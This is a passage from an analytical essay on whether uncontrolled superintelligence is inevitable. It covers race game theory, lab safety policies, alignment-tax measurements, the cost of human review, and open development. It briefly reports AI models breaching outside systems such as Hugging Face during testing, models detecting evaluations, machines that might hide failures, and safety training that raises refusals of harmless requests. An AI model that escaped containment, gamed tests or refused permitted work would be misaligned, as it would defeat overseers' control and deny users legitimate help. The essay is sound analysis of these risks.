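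If q, the chance of keeping control, is above 0.75, then 4q is more than 3 and the prisoner's dilemma remains. A government that puts the chance of losing control at 20% would therefore build even if it knew that its rival had stopped.

When q is between 0 and 0.75, a country now does better by stopping if its rival has stopped, because 3 is more than 4q, but it still does better by building if its rival is building, because q is more than 0. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, both countries stopping or both building, in which neither would want to change its choice alone. Which one they end up in depends on what each expects the other to do.

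Suppose A thinks B will stop with probability p. Stopping is worth 3p to A on average, and building is worth 4qp + q(1 − p). Stopping is better if p is greater than q/(3(1 − q)), which gives the following thresholds.

| Chance of keeping control (q) | How likely the rival must be to stop (p) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | more than 4% |
| 0.25 | more than 11% |
| 0.5 | more than 33% |
| 0.6 | more than 50% |
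| 0.7 | more than 78% |
| 0.75 or higher | no probability is high enough |

A government that thinks superintelligence is unlikely to be controlled needs very little trust in its rivals to stop building, while one that thinks control is fairly likely needs a great deal. Miller's president faces this version of the game. He builds because he can't see what the Chinese are doing, so better monitoring might change his mind, though it would not in the original prisoner's dilemma.

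At q = 0, building is worth nothing to a competitor whatever its rival does, while stopping is worth 3 if the rival also stops.

The cutoff of 0.75 is the invented payoff for both stopping (3) divided by the invented payoff for building alone (4). If a government valued building alone at 30, because it expected to rule the world afterwards, the cutoff would fall to 0.1, and that government would accept an 85% chance of losing control.

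The payoffs also rest on a more questionable assumption, that losing to a rival is as bad as losing control of the machine. Someone who would rather live under a foreign power than die should count them differently. Suppose that a country that stops gets 0.5 if its rival builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, and 0 if the rival loses control. If both build, either machine can ruin both countries, so each gets 1 if both keep control and 0 otherwise. The chance that both keep control is q² if the two risks are independent. Against a rival that is certain to build, stopping is therefore worth 0.5q and building is worth q², so building is better only if q is above 0.5. Below that, a country should stop whatever its rival does, because a second machine would mostly add a second chance of disaster.

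The West Point reasoning depends on a Chinese superintelligence being far worse for the United States than an American one. That is true if both governments can control what they build, but if neither can, it makes little difference which country builds it.

### Builders who expect to keep control

The argument therefore works only if competitors believe they can probably keep control, or are mistaken about the risk in some other way. If all governments feared that nobody could control the machine, and all knew that the others shared this fear, they would have nothing to race for. Vinge's claim that progress would continue even if all governments were in deadly fear is wrong in that case.

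A defender of the argument can reply that such mistakes are likely. Tomasik thought governments might plausibly botch AI development because they did not realize the risks, and that hostility between countries would lead to more errors of judgment. A builder also has a motive to believe the reassuring estimate, since rejecting it would mean giving up the prize.

One government that underestimates the danger may be enough to make a rival build too, even if the rival judges the danger correctly. In the basic game, a government that believes q is 0.9 builds whatever happens. Its rival may correctly believe that q is only 0.3, but once it knows that the first government is building, it gets 0.3 by building and 0 by stopping. This reasoning fails if the rival would prefer defeat to disaster, as in the revised version, but few governments plan for defeat.

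Vinge's phrase "every advance" in automation suggests another way careful people could go wrong, because most advances look controllable when somebody makes them. A government that would refuse to build a superintelligence might approve each of twenty improvements, each with a q close to 1, without knowing which would carry the system past human level. Vinge thought the decisive event might surprise even the researchers, who would believe they were only adjusting parameters in a system that had never done anything remarkable.

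The leading AI companies have already made some mistakes of this kind. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, in 2026 an unreleased model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during testing. OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) alone to contain highly capable models.

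These incidents support both sides. The companies had overestimated their control, which fits the argument, but they discovered this and tightened their precautions before anybody had built a superintelligence. Overconfidence leads to disaster only if it lasts until the mistake can't be undone. This is more likely in a fast takeoff, when there are few early accidents to learn from, or if the machines hide their failures.

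Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that his decision to build depends on his estimate of q. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him as writing that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks builders can change the odds by how carefully they train and test.

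If he is right, q is partly a result of safety research, so partial success in that research can increase the temptation to race. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 would make each machine safer, but it would also move the two countries past the cutoff above which each would build even if it trusted the other to stop. A 20% chance of losing control would remain. This doesn't make the research a mistake, since rivals who are going to build anyway are much better off at 0.8.

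### What the companies promise, and on what conditions

The leading companies' safety policies show how much their caution depends on their rivals. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risk below acceptable levels. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, dropped its pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

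Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives the reasoning in full. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to make its own models acceptably safe regardless of what other developers did. But the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

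Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it makes three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply only to models that could replace its entire research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay if necessary. Under the third commitment, if a competitor finds a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay development.

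These promises don't cover the case where a careless competitor is close behind or ahead, which is the case the inevitability argument is about. Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but did not commit to it. Its position is close to that of a player in the middle range of the game, who will stop if the others do and will otherwise probably build. Anthropic also expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether one of the conditions applies. A company that needs strong evidence about all its rivals may never get it.

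Under the marginal risk section of OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

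The last condition limits how far standards can fall. Two companies with this rule could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay safer than the other. But the most careless developer could still lead everyone else to lower their standards to just above its own. The test of overall risk may not prevent this, because once a rival has released a dangerous system, each further one may seem to add little risk. The clause may not last either, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023.

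Both companies have made promises that take their rivals' actions into account, and Anthropic has withdrawn one partly because of its rivals. This does not show that either company has lowered its actual safeguards for that reason. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, found that Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment without lowering any existing safety measure. But a pause commitment matters most when existing measures are no longer enough.

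Many people had relied on the old promise. A participant in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. Each broken promise makes the next one less believable, which does real harm when competitors' decisions depend on trust.

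The companies' conduct later in 2026 fits the inevitability argument less well. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. According to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, the company did this "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

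A player in a strict prisoner's dilemma would never pause like this. But a delay of a few weeks does not lose the race, and a company has selfish reasons to avoid an accident that would bring lawsuits and new regulation. These pauses show that rivalry does not always force every company to move as fast as it can, but no company has offered to stop for years while a rival continued, and short pauses are not evidence that one would.

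Several competitors say they would slow down together. According to InfoCom, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google and Elon Musk supported Amodei when he called for this in September. OpenAI said it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google's DeepMind for weeks. Lawyers warned that American courts might treat an agreement among the leading laboratories as an illegal restriction of output. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, suspected that the leaders wanted to protect their lead by setting the rules for everyone else.

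It is easy to express support for a joint slowdown, which would be in the leaders' interest if Gomez is right. OpenAI has gone a little further by publishing its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though it described the figures as commercially sensitive. It hoped they would help establish a shared measure of progress. Publishing them gives rivals information they would need to stop together.

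### How talk of a race can help start one

If the outcome depends on what each competitor expects of the others, then talking about an arms race can change the outcome. Tomasik warned that popularizing the idea of an AI arms race too openly might be unwise, "lest we accelerate the race". A friend had pointed out to him that governments might take the idea seriously and start racing earlier, which would leave less time to prepare.

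The game shows how this could happen. Suppose q is 0.5 and each government thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will stop. That is above the threshold of one third, so both stop. If a series of speeches about the race lowers each estimate to 30%, both build, although neither has learned anything new about the technology. Each then sees the other building and concludes that the speeches were right. The inevitability argument can have the same effect, since competitors who believe it expect the others not to stop. When q is above 0.75, however, they would build regardless of such talk.

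Tomasik raised this worry but judged the danger to be small, partly because governments and film audiences already knew about the idea of superpowerful AI. He added that governments would have to understand the technology before they could develop ways to verify an agreement, and that talk of an arms race made the need for cooperation much clearer. He also thought governments that considered the problem decades ahead would be more likely to negotiate than to panic, because a country would lose little ground by waiting.

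That last reason was better in 2013 than it is now. Most AI research was public then, and no country had much of a lead to lose. In 2026 the American president cites the race with China as a reason not to slow down, and the Chinese officials whose expectations matter most hear him say it.

The essayist Scott Alexander argued against the race metaphor in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He argued that nobody won a race for electricity or the car in a way that changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has both. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. He thought AI was more like the stealth bomber, since a country two years behind has somewhat worse AI and can catch up. In the game, this would raise the payoff for stopping while a rival builds. If that payoff exceeded the payoff for racing, the reason to follow the rival would disappear.

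Alexander allowed one exception, a very fast takeoff in which the first country to cross a threshold pulls far ahead overnight. But he expected the builder to lose control in that case, because it would have no time to correct the machine at one level before it reached the next. The chance of keeping control would therefore be lowest in the case where the prize was largest. He accused many people of inconsistency for dismissing safety worries on the grounds that AI is just another technology, then refusing any delay on the grounds that the race is too important to lose.

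His two cases leave out an intermediate one, in which a takeoff lasts a year or two. A country six months behind might then never catch up, while the leader might still have time to test each new system before building the next. A government that expects this can believe, without contradiction, both that it must win and that it can keep control.

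## The cost of building in constraints

Even a ruthless government would prefer a safe superintelligence to an unconstrained one if the safe version were just as capable and just as quick to build, so competitors could all keep building without producing an unconstrained one. The inevitability argument therefore depends on how much performance or development time a builder gives up to make a system safe.

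Researchers now often use the term "alignment tax" for what a developer gives up by building in constraints. The entry *alignment tax* on the forum LessWrong describes the two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, and with the maximum tax, the safe version loses all its performance. For the arms race argument to work, the tax only has to be larger than some competitor is willing to accept.

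### Rules that weaken the machine

Vinge wrote in 1993 that any rules "strict enough to be effective" would produce a machine clearly less able than the "unfettered versions", so human competition would favour the more dangerous models. He gave no argument for this, but a plausible one is that builders can't foresee every situation, so a rule that reliably prevents harm has to forbid a broad class of actions, including many useful ones. Cade's government faced a version of this problem, because it could restrict its machine's data only by accepting worse decisions.

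In *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, for example, Sotala objected to AIs that only advise because people must read the advice, decide what to do, and give the AI its next assignment, while a rival's AI acts at once. Sotala thought the temptation to remove people from this process would be "immense", and that even small groups could give in to it as computing power became cheaper.

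Sotala argued more generally that a handicap severe enough to make an AI powerless would also make it useless to most potential buyers. Even if "a piece of electronic cheese" could guarantee an AI's good behaviour, builders would leave it out if it reduced what they could achieve by too much.

Sotala, who advocated Friendly AI, used the inevitability argument against a rival safety proposal, but it threatens his own as well. If somebody will eventually skip any precaution that is too burdensome, somebody will eventually skip Friendliness if it is too burdensome. His position holds only if Friendliness adds little burden, or if a Friendly machine arrives early enough to stop the others.

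### Safety in what the machine wants

The Friendly AI advocates hoped to make an AI safe without slowing it down, by building safety into its goals. Yudkowsky complained in 2001 that people imagined layers of safeguards against problems that would arise only long after an AI had started to go wrong. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. A person who decides to cross the street needs no rule against paving it over, because they already understand what crossing the street is for. An AI with good goals could likewise use all its intelligence to pursue them without waiting for permission, and would react as fast as Sotala's unrestricted rival. Yudkowsky still wanted safeguards against malfunctions, but he expected a Friendly AI to agree that they were necessary and help build them.

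This answer removes much of the performance penalty, but some remains in Yudkowsky's own examples. He imagined an AI at an advertising company that refuses to target cigarette advertisements and tells its employer to buy a simpler tool. Another AI, working on nanotechnology, gladly develops defences but refuses to develop weapons. These AIs are worse products for customers who want the advertisements or the weapons, and the competitors in an arms race include defence ministries.

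Building in constraints also takes time, because somebody has to work out which goals to give the machine, find a way to instil them, and test whether this has worked. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* rates safety proposals by how well the resulting system performs, how much it costs, and how soon it would be ready. Training AIs to have human values does very well on performance and fairly well on cost, but not very well on date, because it is probably harder to get right than the alternatives.

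Constraints can make a system need more computing power or take longer to develop, and these affect a race differently. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave figures for both in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, soon after the release of ChatGPT. If a system is safe enough only when it writes two answers to every request and keeps the better one, it needs twice as much computing power for as long as it runs, a performance tax of 100%. His example for development time was turning GPT-3 into a model that followed instructions, which took OpenAI about nine months. A rival that skipped this work could have released its model nine months earlier, but would have gained no lasting advantage in performance.

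Development can also get faster. By the time Leike was writing, OpenAI could do a similar job within three months by reusing its data and code. A careful group that publishes its methods can reduce the delay for everyone, including rivals that would not have funded the research themselves. But Leike expected existing methods to stop working once models did tasks that people struggled to evaluate, so later generations may bring new delays.

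Estimates of how much building in constraints would delay a project have grown. In 2001, Yudkowsky predicted that Friendliness would take at most a tenth of the programmer-hours needed for the rest of the AI. Differences in funding and talent would therefore matter more than the time a project saved by skipping it. He made an exception for a world where builders had enough computing power to evolve an AI instead of designing it, as de Garis tried to do with his circuits. Friendliness would then take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that skipped it would finish first. Modern AI is closer to this exception than to his main case, since builders train networks with enormous computing power and design little of what the networks learn.

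By 2017 Yudkowsky had become much more pessimistic. In *aligning adds time*, he compared a project that takes every shortcut with one careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of success. He expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the careless project took two years, the careful one would take at least three; if it took ten, at least twelve. Part of the delay would come from waiting for people to approve major steps, so the human slowness in Sotala's example would also affect the machine's construction. Yudkowsky supported the estimate mainly with analogies, such as NASA software that cost 100 times as much per line as ordinary code. These analogies make a substantial delay plausible but can't establish how long it would be.

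Actual spending is closer to his first estimate. Leike guessed that aligning GPT-3 had cost 5 to 20% as much as developing it. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reported that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's AI research computing in a sample week in July. But companies chose these amounts for the systems they had, and a superintelligence may need far more.

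### What safety training costs today

Since 2025, researchers have measured the performance cost directly in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. The refusals included long chains of reasoning for one version and a short, fixed thought for the other. The researchers then gave both versions three tests of mathematics and science, along with 1,000 new harmful questions.

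| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training with a short, fixed thought | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The results fit Vinge's claim well. The only training that nearly eliminated harmful answers left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before it was trained to reason. But this training was crude and took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so the results are weak evidence of what a more careful developer could achieve.

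More recent methods reduce accuracy much less. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on safety and reasoning together. At each training step, their program calculates one change to the network that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would worsen reasoning. Suppose a network has only two adjustable numbers, the safety change is (3, −2) and the reasoning change is (0, 1). The −2 would worsen reasoning, so the program uses (3, 0) as the safety change instead.

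With this method, the average safety score of a model with 7 billion parameters rose from 44 to 93, while its average on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. A model twice that size went from 73.4 to 73.8 on the same five tests, and one with 671 billion parameters fell from 86.6 to 85.3 on a knowledge test. However, the smallest model lost six points on one coding test, and the middle one's average rose only because it solved one more problem in a 30-problem mathematics competition. Still, these losses are far smaller than those Huang and colleagues found.

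The main remaining cost is that the model refuses more harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on harmless questions that look dangerous. The share it refused rose from 4.7% to 22.3%, and was 47.7% without extra training on harmless examples. An older method refused only 2% of these questions but gave safe responses to just 59% of the harmful requests. This is what one would expect if effective rules have to be broad, although such questions are much rarer in ordinary use.

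All these methods teach a model to refuse. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), researchers took an approach closer to Friendly AI by training a small model on 2,700 documents about compassion. They found no loss on the one capability test they ran. This is thin evidence, but it gives no sign that better values make a model less capable.

### What human approval costs

Human approval is far more expensive. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025) studied 220 tasks from professional work that took human experts an average of 404 minutes each. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, taking about 4.5 minutes per task. But an expert needed 109 minutes to review the result, and preferred it to a human expert's work only 39% of the time. If the expert redid the other 61%, the average time would be 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as an expert working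 alone. Letting GPT-5 make repeated attempts raised this to 1.39. An expert working alone cost 474 times as much as GPT-5 without review, but only 1.18 to 1.63 times as much as GPT-5 with review.

Most of the 360 minutes was spent replacing work that wasn't good enough, and newer models do better. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculated that if GPT-5 never made a mistake but an expert still reviewed everything, the process would take about 113.5 minutes. That is 3.6 times as fast as an expert working alone, but about 25 times slower than a perfect GPT-5 without review. This somewhat overstates the disadvantage of requiring review, because Patwardhan and colleagues did not count the time supervisors spend reviewing human work.

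But people do not have to approve everything. If an expert reviewed only 1% of a perfect model's work, the work would take about 5.6 minutes on average, 72 times as fast as an expert alone, though it is hard to know which 1% to review.

Lijo also worked out when checking stops being worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find an existing error, fixing it takes R minutes, and a missed error takes up c minutes later. In the first minute of checking, the reviewer has about a 1/κ chance of finding an error if there is one, and each error found saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the model's error rate is above κ/(c − R). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is 0.85%. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate was below this threshold, somebody would have to check 352 pieces of its work and find no errors.

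The threshold depends on who bears the damage from errors. If the company using the AI bears only a tenth of it, the company will set c at 60, and its threshold will rise to 10%. At an error rate of 5%, it would stop checking even though checking was still worthwhile for society as a whole. The same incentive would be much stronger with a superintelligence, because a disaster would do far more damage than the company that built it could pay for.

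Overconfidence makes this worse. Lijo ran an experiment in which one AI checked company reports drafted by another, each with nine figures. When he told the reviewer that the drafter made ten times fewer errors than it really did, the reviewer worked faster and checked seven fewer figures per report. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the reports, compared with none when he gave it the true rate.

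Human involvement can also improve a system's performance. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) found that an AI was more accurate with support from radiologists. It estimates that the AI alone performed like a radiologist with 45 years of experience, and that human support added the equivalent of another four years. In such cases, a competitor that removes people from the process would have a faster but less accurate system.

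### When safety helps a product sell

Customers often prefer the safer model because it is also easier to use. Leike reported that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions over the original 175-billion-parameter model, so the alignment tax in this case was negative. But his comparison left out the effect of refusals and content restrictions, which customers may dislike. More people adopted Stable Diffusion and Midjourney than OpenAI's more restricted image generator, DALL·E 2, although the products also differed in other ways. Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch easily.

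Anthropic expects safety to pay off commercially, but without much certainty. According to Wang and Soni, the company says in its prospectus that the market will reward reliable and trustworthy systems. It also calls safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and says this work competes with computing power and talent for limited funds. The risk of being sued gives companies another selfish reason for caution. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic named lawsuits over harm from its models among the risks to its business.

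These incentives reward safety that customers and courts can see. A machine that behaved well until it was powerful enough to misbehave would sell as well as one with good goals. A government that built a superintelligence for its own use would face no pressure from customers.

### What could carry over to a superintelligence

Human approval is likely to slow down a superintelligence too, because people will not read or think much faster. If a perfect GPT-5 worked ten times faster, the process would speed up by only about 4% with full human review, but tenfold without it. The more capable the machine, the more its builder gains by removing people from the process, as Sotala argued. People would also have less to contribute, since a superintelligence would gain little from a radiologist's opinion. Approval could remain practical where people can check a result much more easily than they can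 produce it, as with a proof that a computer can verify.

The low cost of newer safety training is less certain to carry over to superintelligence. Builders could apply Sun and colleagues' method to any network they train in small steps, provided they can score its behaviour for safety. In the experiment, another language model did the scoring and only had to recognize ordinary harmful answers. People and weaker AIs may be unable to recognize a superintelligence's dangerous plans. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that models may detect when somebody is testing them, which limits what researchers can learn from the tests. Researchers have therefore measured only the cost of good behaviour in tests, not the cost of giving a superintelligence good goals.

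Refusals of harmless requests matter less for a superintelligence than for a commercial chatbot. They come from training a model that often can't tell a harmless request from a harmful one, and a more intelligent system should make fewer such mistakes. But good goals would still keep the system from doing some things its builder wanted, such as developing weapons.

Of the burdens that constraints impose, added development time is the hardest to predict, because AI now does some of the safety research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described an experiment from April 2026 in which nine AI agents worked on a safety problem for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. They closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. But AI also speeds up the work of making models more capable. In *Anthropic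 Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own AI development. Sotala's argument applies here too, with the researchers as the people who slow the system down. According to CBS News, Anthropic also acknowledges in the filing that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

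If AI made it ten times faster both to build a superintelligence and to constrain it, a project that took 50% longer than one without constraints would still take 50% longer, but a two-year delay would shrink to about ten weeks. The delay would shrink less if people still had to approve the results.

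## Many developers and the chance of one careless one

Some developers will skip safety constraints they find too burdensome. But even if nearly every project accepted them, a large enough number of projects would probably include one that cut corners or made a mistake. On this view, development is too widely distributed for any one group's care to prevent uncontrolled superintelligence.

### The chance of at least one failure

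Suppose n projects are trying to build a superintelligence, and each has probability p of producing an unconstrained one. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that none of them produces an unconstrained one is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Projects (n) | p = 5% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
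| 100 | 99.4% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 63% |

The same formula shows how much one project can lower the total risk by being careful. If one of 20 projects with a 5% risk each made itself perfectly safe, the total risk would fall from 64.2% to 62.3%. With 100 projects, it would fall by only 0.03 percentage points. The project would do far more good by helping the others. If it published a method that cut every project's risk from 5% to 0.5%, the total for 100 projects would fall from 99.4% to 39%.

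Real projects copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose they all use the same safety method, and there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw. If it does, each project has a 50% chance of failing, and if it doesn't, none of them fails. Each project's overall risk is then 5%, but the chance that at least one of 20 projects fails is about 10%, compared with 64% if their failures were independent. Adding another 80 projects hardly changes the 10%.

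The risk p also differs between projects. Suppose five careful leaders each have a 1% risk and 15 latecomers each have a 10% risk. The chance that at least one fails is 80%, and it would still be 79% if the five leaders had no risk at all. Risks can change over time too, because developers learn from each other's accidents and take more chances when a rival is close.

The formula also assumes that every project finishes. Many will run out of money, merge or give up. If only one project in five builds a superintelligence, a 5% risk for those that do becomes a 1% risk for each project that starts, and the total for 20 projects falls from 64% to 18%. If the first superintelligence blocked all later ones, the total risk would be the first project's 5%. But n is the number of attempts, which can be much larger than the number of companies. Five companies that each build four generations of superintelligence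 make 20 attempts, although a company's later attempts will have much in common with its earlier ones.

### Why people expected many builders

In the 2000s, people who expected many developers usually pointed to the falling price of computing power. If the price halves every two years, a calculation that costs $1 billion today will cost about $1 million in 20 years. A university department could eventually afford a project that once only a government could, and later a hobbyist could too.

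Researchers also published their methods, and some gave away their code. In 2008, Goertzel's company Novamente and the Singularity Institute jointly paid for the start of OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general AI. Anyone could use its code, including the kind of careless developer the institute feared. Goertzel recalled the funding in his 2010 essay on the institute's "Scary Idea".

Yudkowsky joked that, under a "Moore's Law for Mad Science", the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* quotes the joke, which is modelled on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

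If the minimum IQ needed for a project fell by one point every 18 months, the number of qualified people would grow extremely fast, because very high scores are so rare. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the minimum were 190, about 8 people in a world of 8 billion would reach it. Fifteen years later the minimum would be 180, and nearly 400 people would reach it. After another 15 years, about 12,000 would. IQ tests can't really measure such extreme scores, but the calculation shows how a steady fall in a project's difficulty could rapidly increase the number of people able to carry it out.

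But a small group could be clever enough to build a superintelligence and still lack the necessary computers, money or cooperation from other people. Similarly, many physicists understand how a nuclear bomb works, but hardly any of them can get the plutonium.

The critic Dale Carrico argued about this with Nick Tarleton, one of the "Singularitarians" who thought superintelligence might be near and deserved much more attention. Tarleton accepted that people don't build everything they can. But he thought advanced AI and molecular nanotechnology (machines that assemble things atom by atom) could allow small groups to transform the world largely independently of social and political forces. In *Still More on Superlativity*, Carrico (2007) replied that marginal subcultures could not on their own bring about the outcomes they dreamed of. He thought technological development was a social struggle,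 too complex and unpredictable for any group to carry out a plan from start to finish. He granted that new technology sometimes shifts power suddenly, and expected malware to do so many times.

Tarleton answered that how much a small group with modest resources can do is largely a technical question, which analyzing the group's psychology can't settle. Once a few skilled people can develop a very useful technology with resources that are easy to get, somebody probably will. He thought AI was probably not far from that point and was getting closer as more research was published. He agreed that society's motives matter more for technologies that only a state or a huge corporation can afford. But he added that large organizations could pay for the first version of such a technology and smaller ones could then "hack" it, as had happened with computers.

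Carrico's supporters doubted that such AI was feasible. An anonymous participant asked them which advances would justify serious work on safety. One advance the participant suggested was an AI that could prove major open problems in mathematics, which one of Carrico's allies conceded would be "pretty interesting". AI has since done this, so the doubts look much weaker than in 2007. But the AI that solved the Navier–Stokes problem came from one of the richest AI companies, and no small group working on its own has built anything comparable. Carrico was right that such a system would need the support of a large part of society, including investors, chip makers and power companies. Tarleton's second route, however, does not require small groups to build the first such system.

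### Goertzel's case for building in the open

Tarleton was making a prediction, and he called the prospect of small groups with advanced AI "worth worrying about". Whether people should spread the ability to build it is a separate question, since someone can expect that ability to spread and still try to prevent it. Goertzel thought advanced AI was nearly inevitable and also recommended developing it in the open.

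His 2010 essay was a reply to people who had told him they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that it would not kill everybody. He reconstructed the argument behind their fear, which relied on a very fast or "hard" takeoff and two claims about values. The first claim was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. The second was that human values are fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon lose respect for the real ones.

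Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible and agreed much less with the rest. He thought human values were robust, since they had already changed many times and taken many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely before some AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person. He expected progress toward that level to be fairly gradual. He thought people would have to experiment on early systems before anyone could estimate where a hard takeoff would lead.

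He therefore wanted researchers to build artificial toddlers, helpers for scientists, game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Humanity would then decide together what to do next, such as building a superhuman AI, pausing, or creating an "AGI Nanny" to stop people from misusing AI and other technologies.

He thought waiting for a proof of safety was hopeless. A proof about a real machine depends on assumptions about physics, which scientists keep revising, and nobody knew how to turn "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. He suspected that any highly intelligent system that runs on realistic computers must be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build. Delay would also do harm, because people were dying of diseases that advanced AI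 might cure.

His defence of human values misses part of the worry. Values may be robust in people, who pass them on by living together, but still be hard to put into a machine. If a programmer leaves out something important, the machine has the wrong values from the start, even if they never drift.

In *Ben Goertzel* (2010), a LessWrong discussion of Goertzel's essay, one participant argued that people already fail to control systems less intelligent than a person, such as companies that pursue money without creating value and governments that pursue growth that will not last. The participant asked how people who can't stop these will curb a machine at least as intelligent as they are. Another participant pointed out that people are still better off than they were a century ago.

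Goertzel had also suggested that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. A participant defended a similar view, arguing that a very intelligent AI would need empathy because it would otherwise miss the gains from cooperating with people. The economic principle of comparative advantage partly supports this. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still does better to hire one, because that leaves more time for legal work. Others replied that the lawyer can't turn the secretary into a second lawyer. If a superintelligence could use people's atoms or energy for something more productive, trading with them would not be its best option. It might also lose more by waiting for slow humans than it gained from their work.

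This objection removes one reason to expect a machine to be kind by default, but Goertzel wanted early experiments partly to learn how to make a machine care about people. He and the institute agreed on more than the essay suggests. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a debate between the institute's director and its critic, begins with a list of points on which the two seemed to agree, including that humanity was on a risky course.

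A more direct problem with openness is that publishing early AI systems would give malicious people what they need to do harm. Goertzel recognized this problem. He was much more worried about "nasty humans" using early AIs for massive destruction than about a hard takeoff, and he granted that such people might hastily create a superhuman AI that then did harm of its own accord.

Whether openness reduces the total risk depends on how much it changes p and n. Suppose it doubles the number of projects from 20 to 40 and, by spreading what researchers learn about safety, halves each project's risk from 5% to 2.5%. The chance of at least one failure hardly changes, at about 64% in both cases. Openness therefore helps only if it reduces the risk per project by a larger factor than it increases the number of projects. That seems more likely when developers publish safety methods than when they publish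 complete systems.

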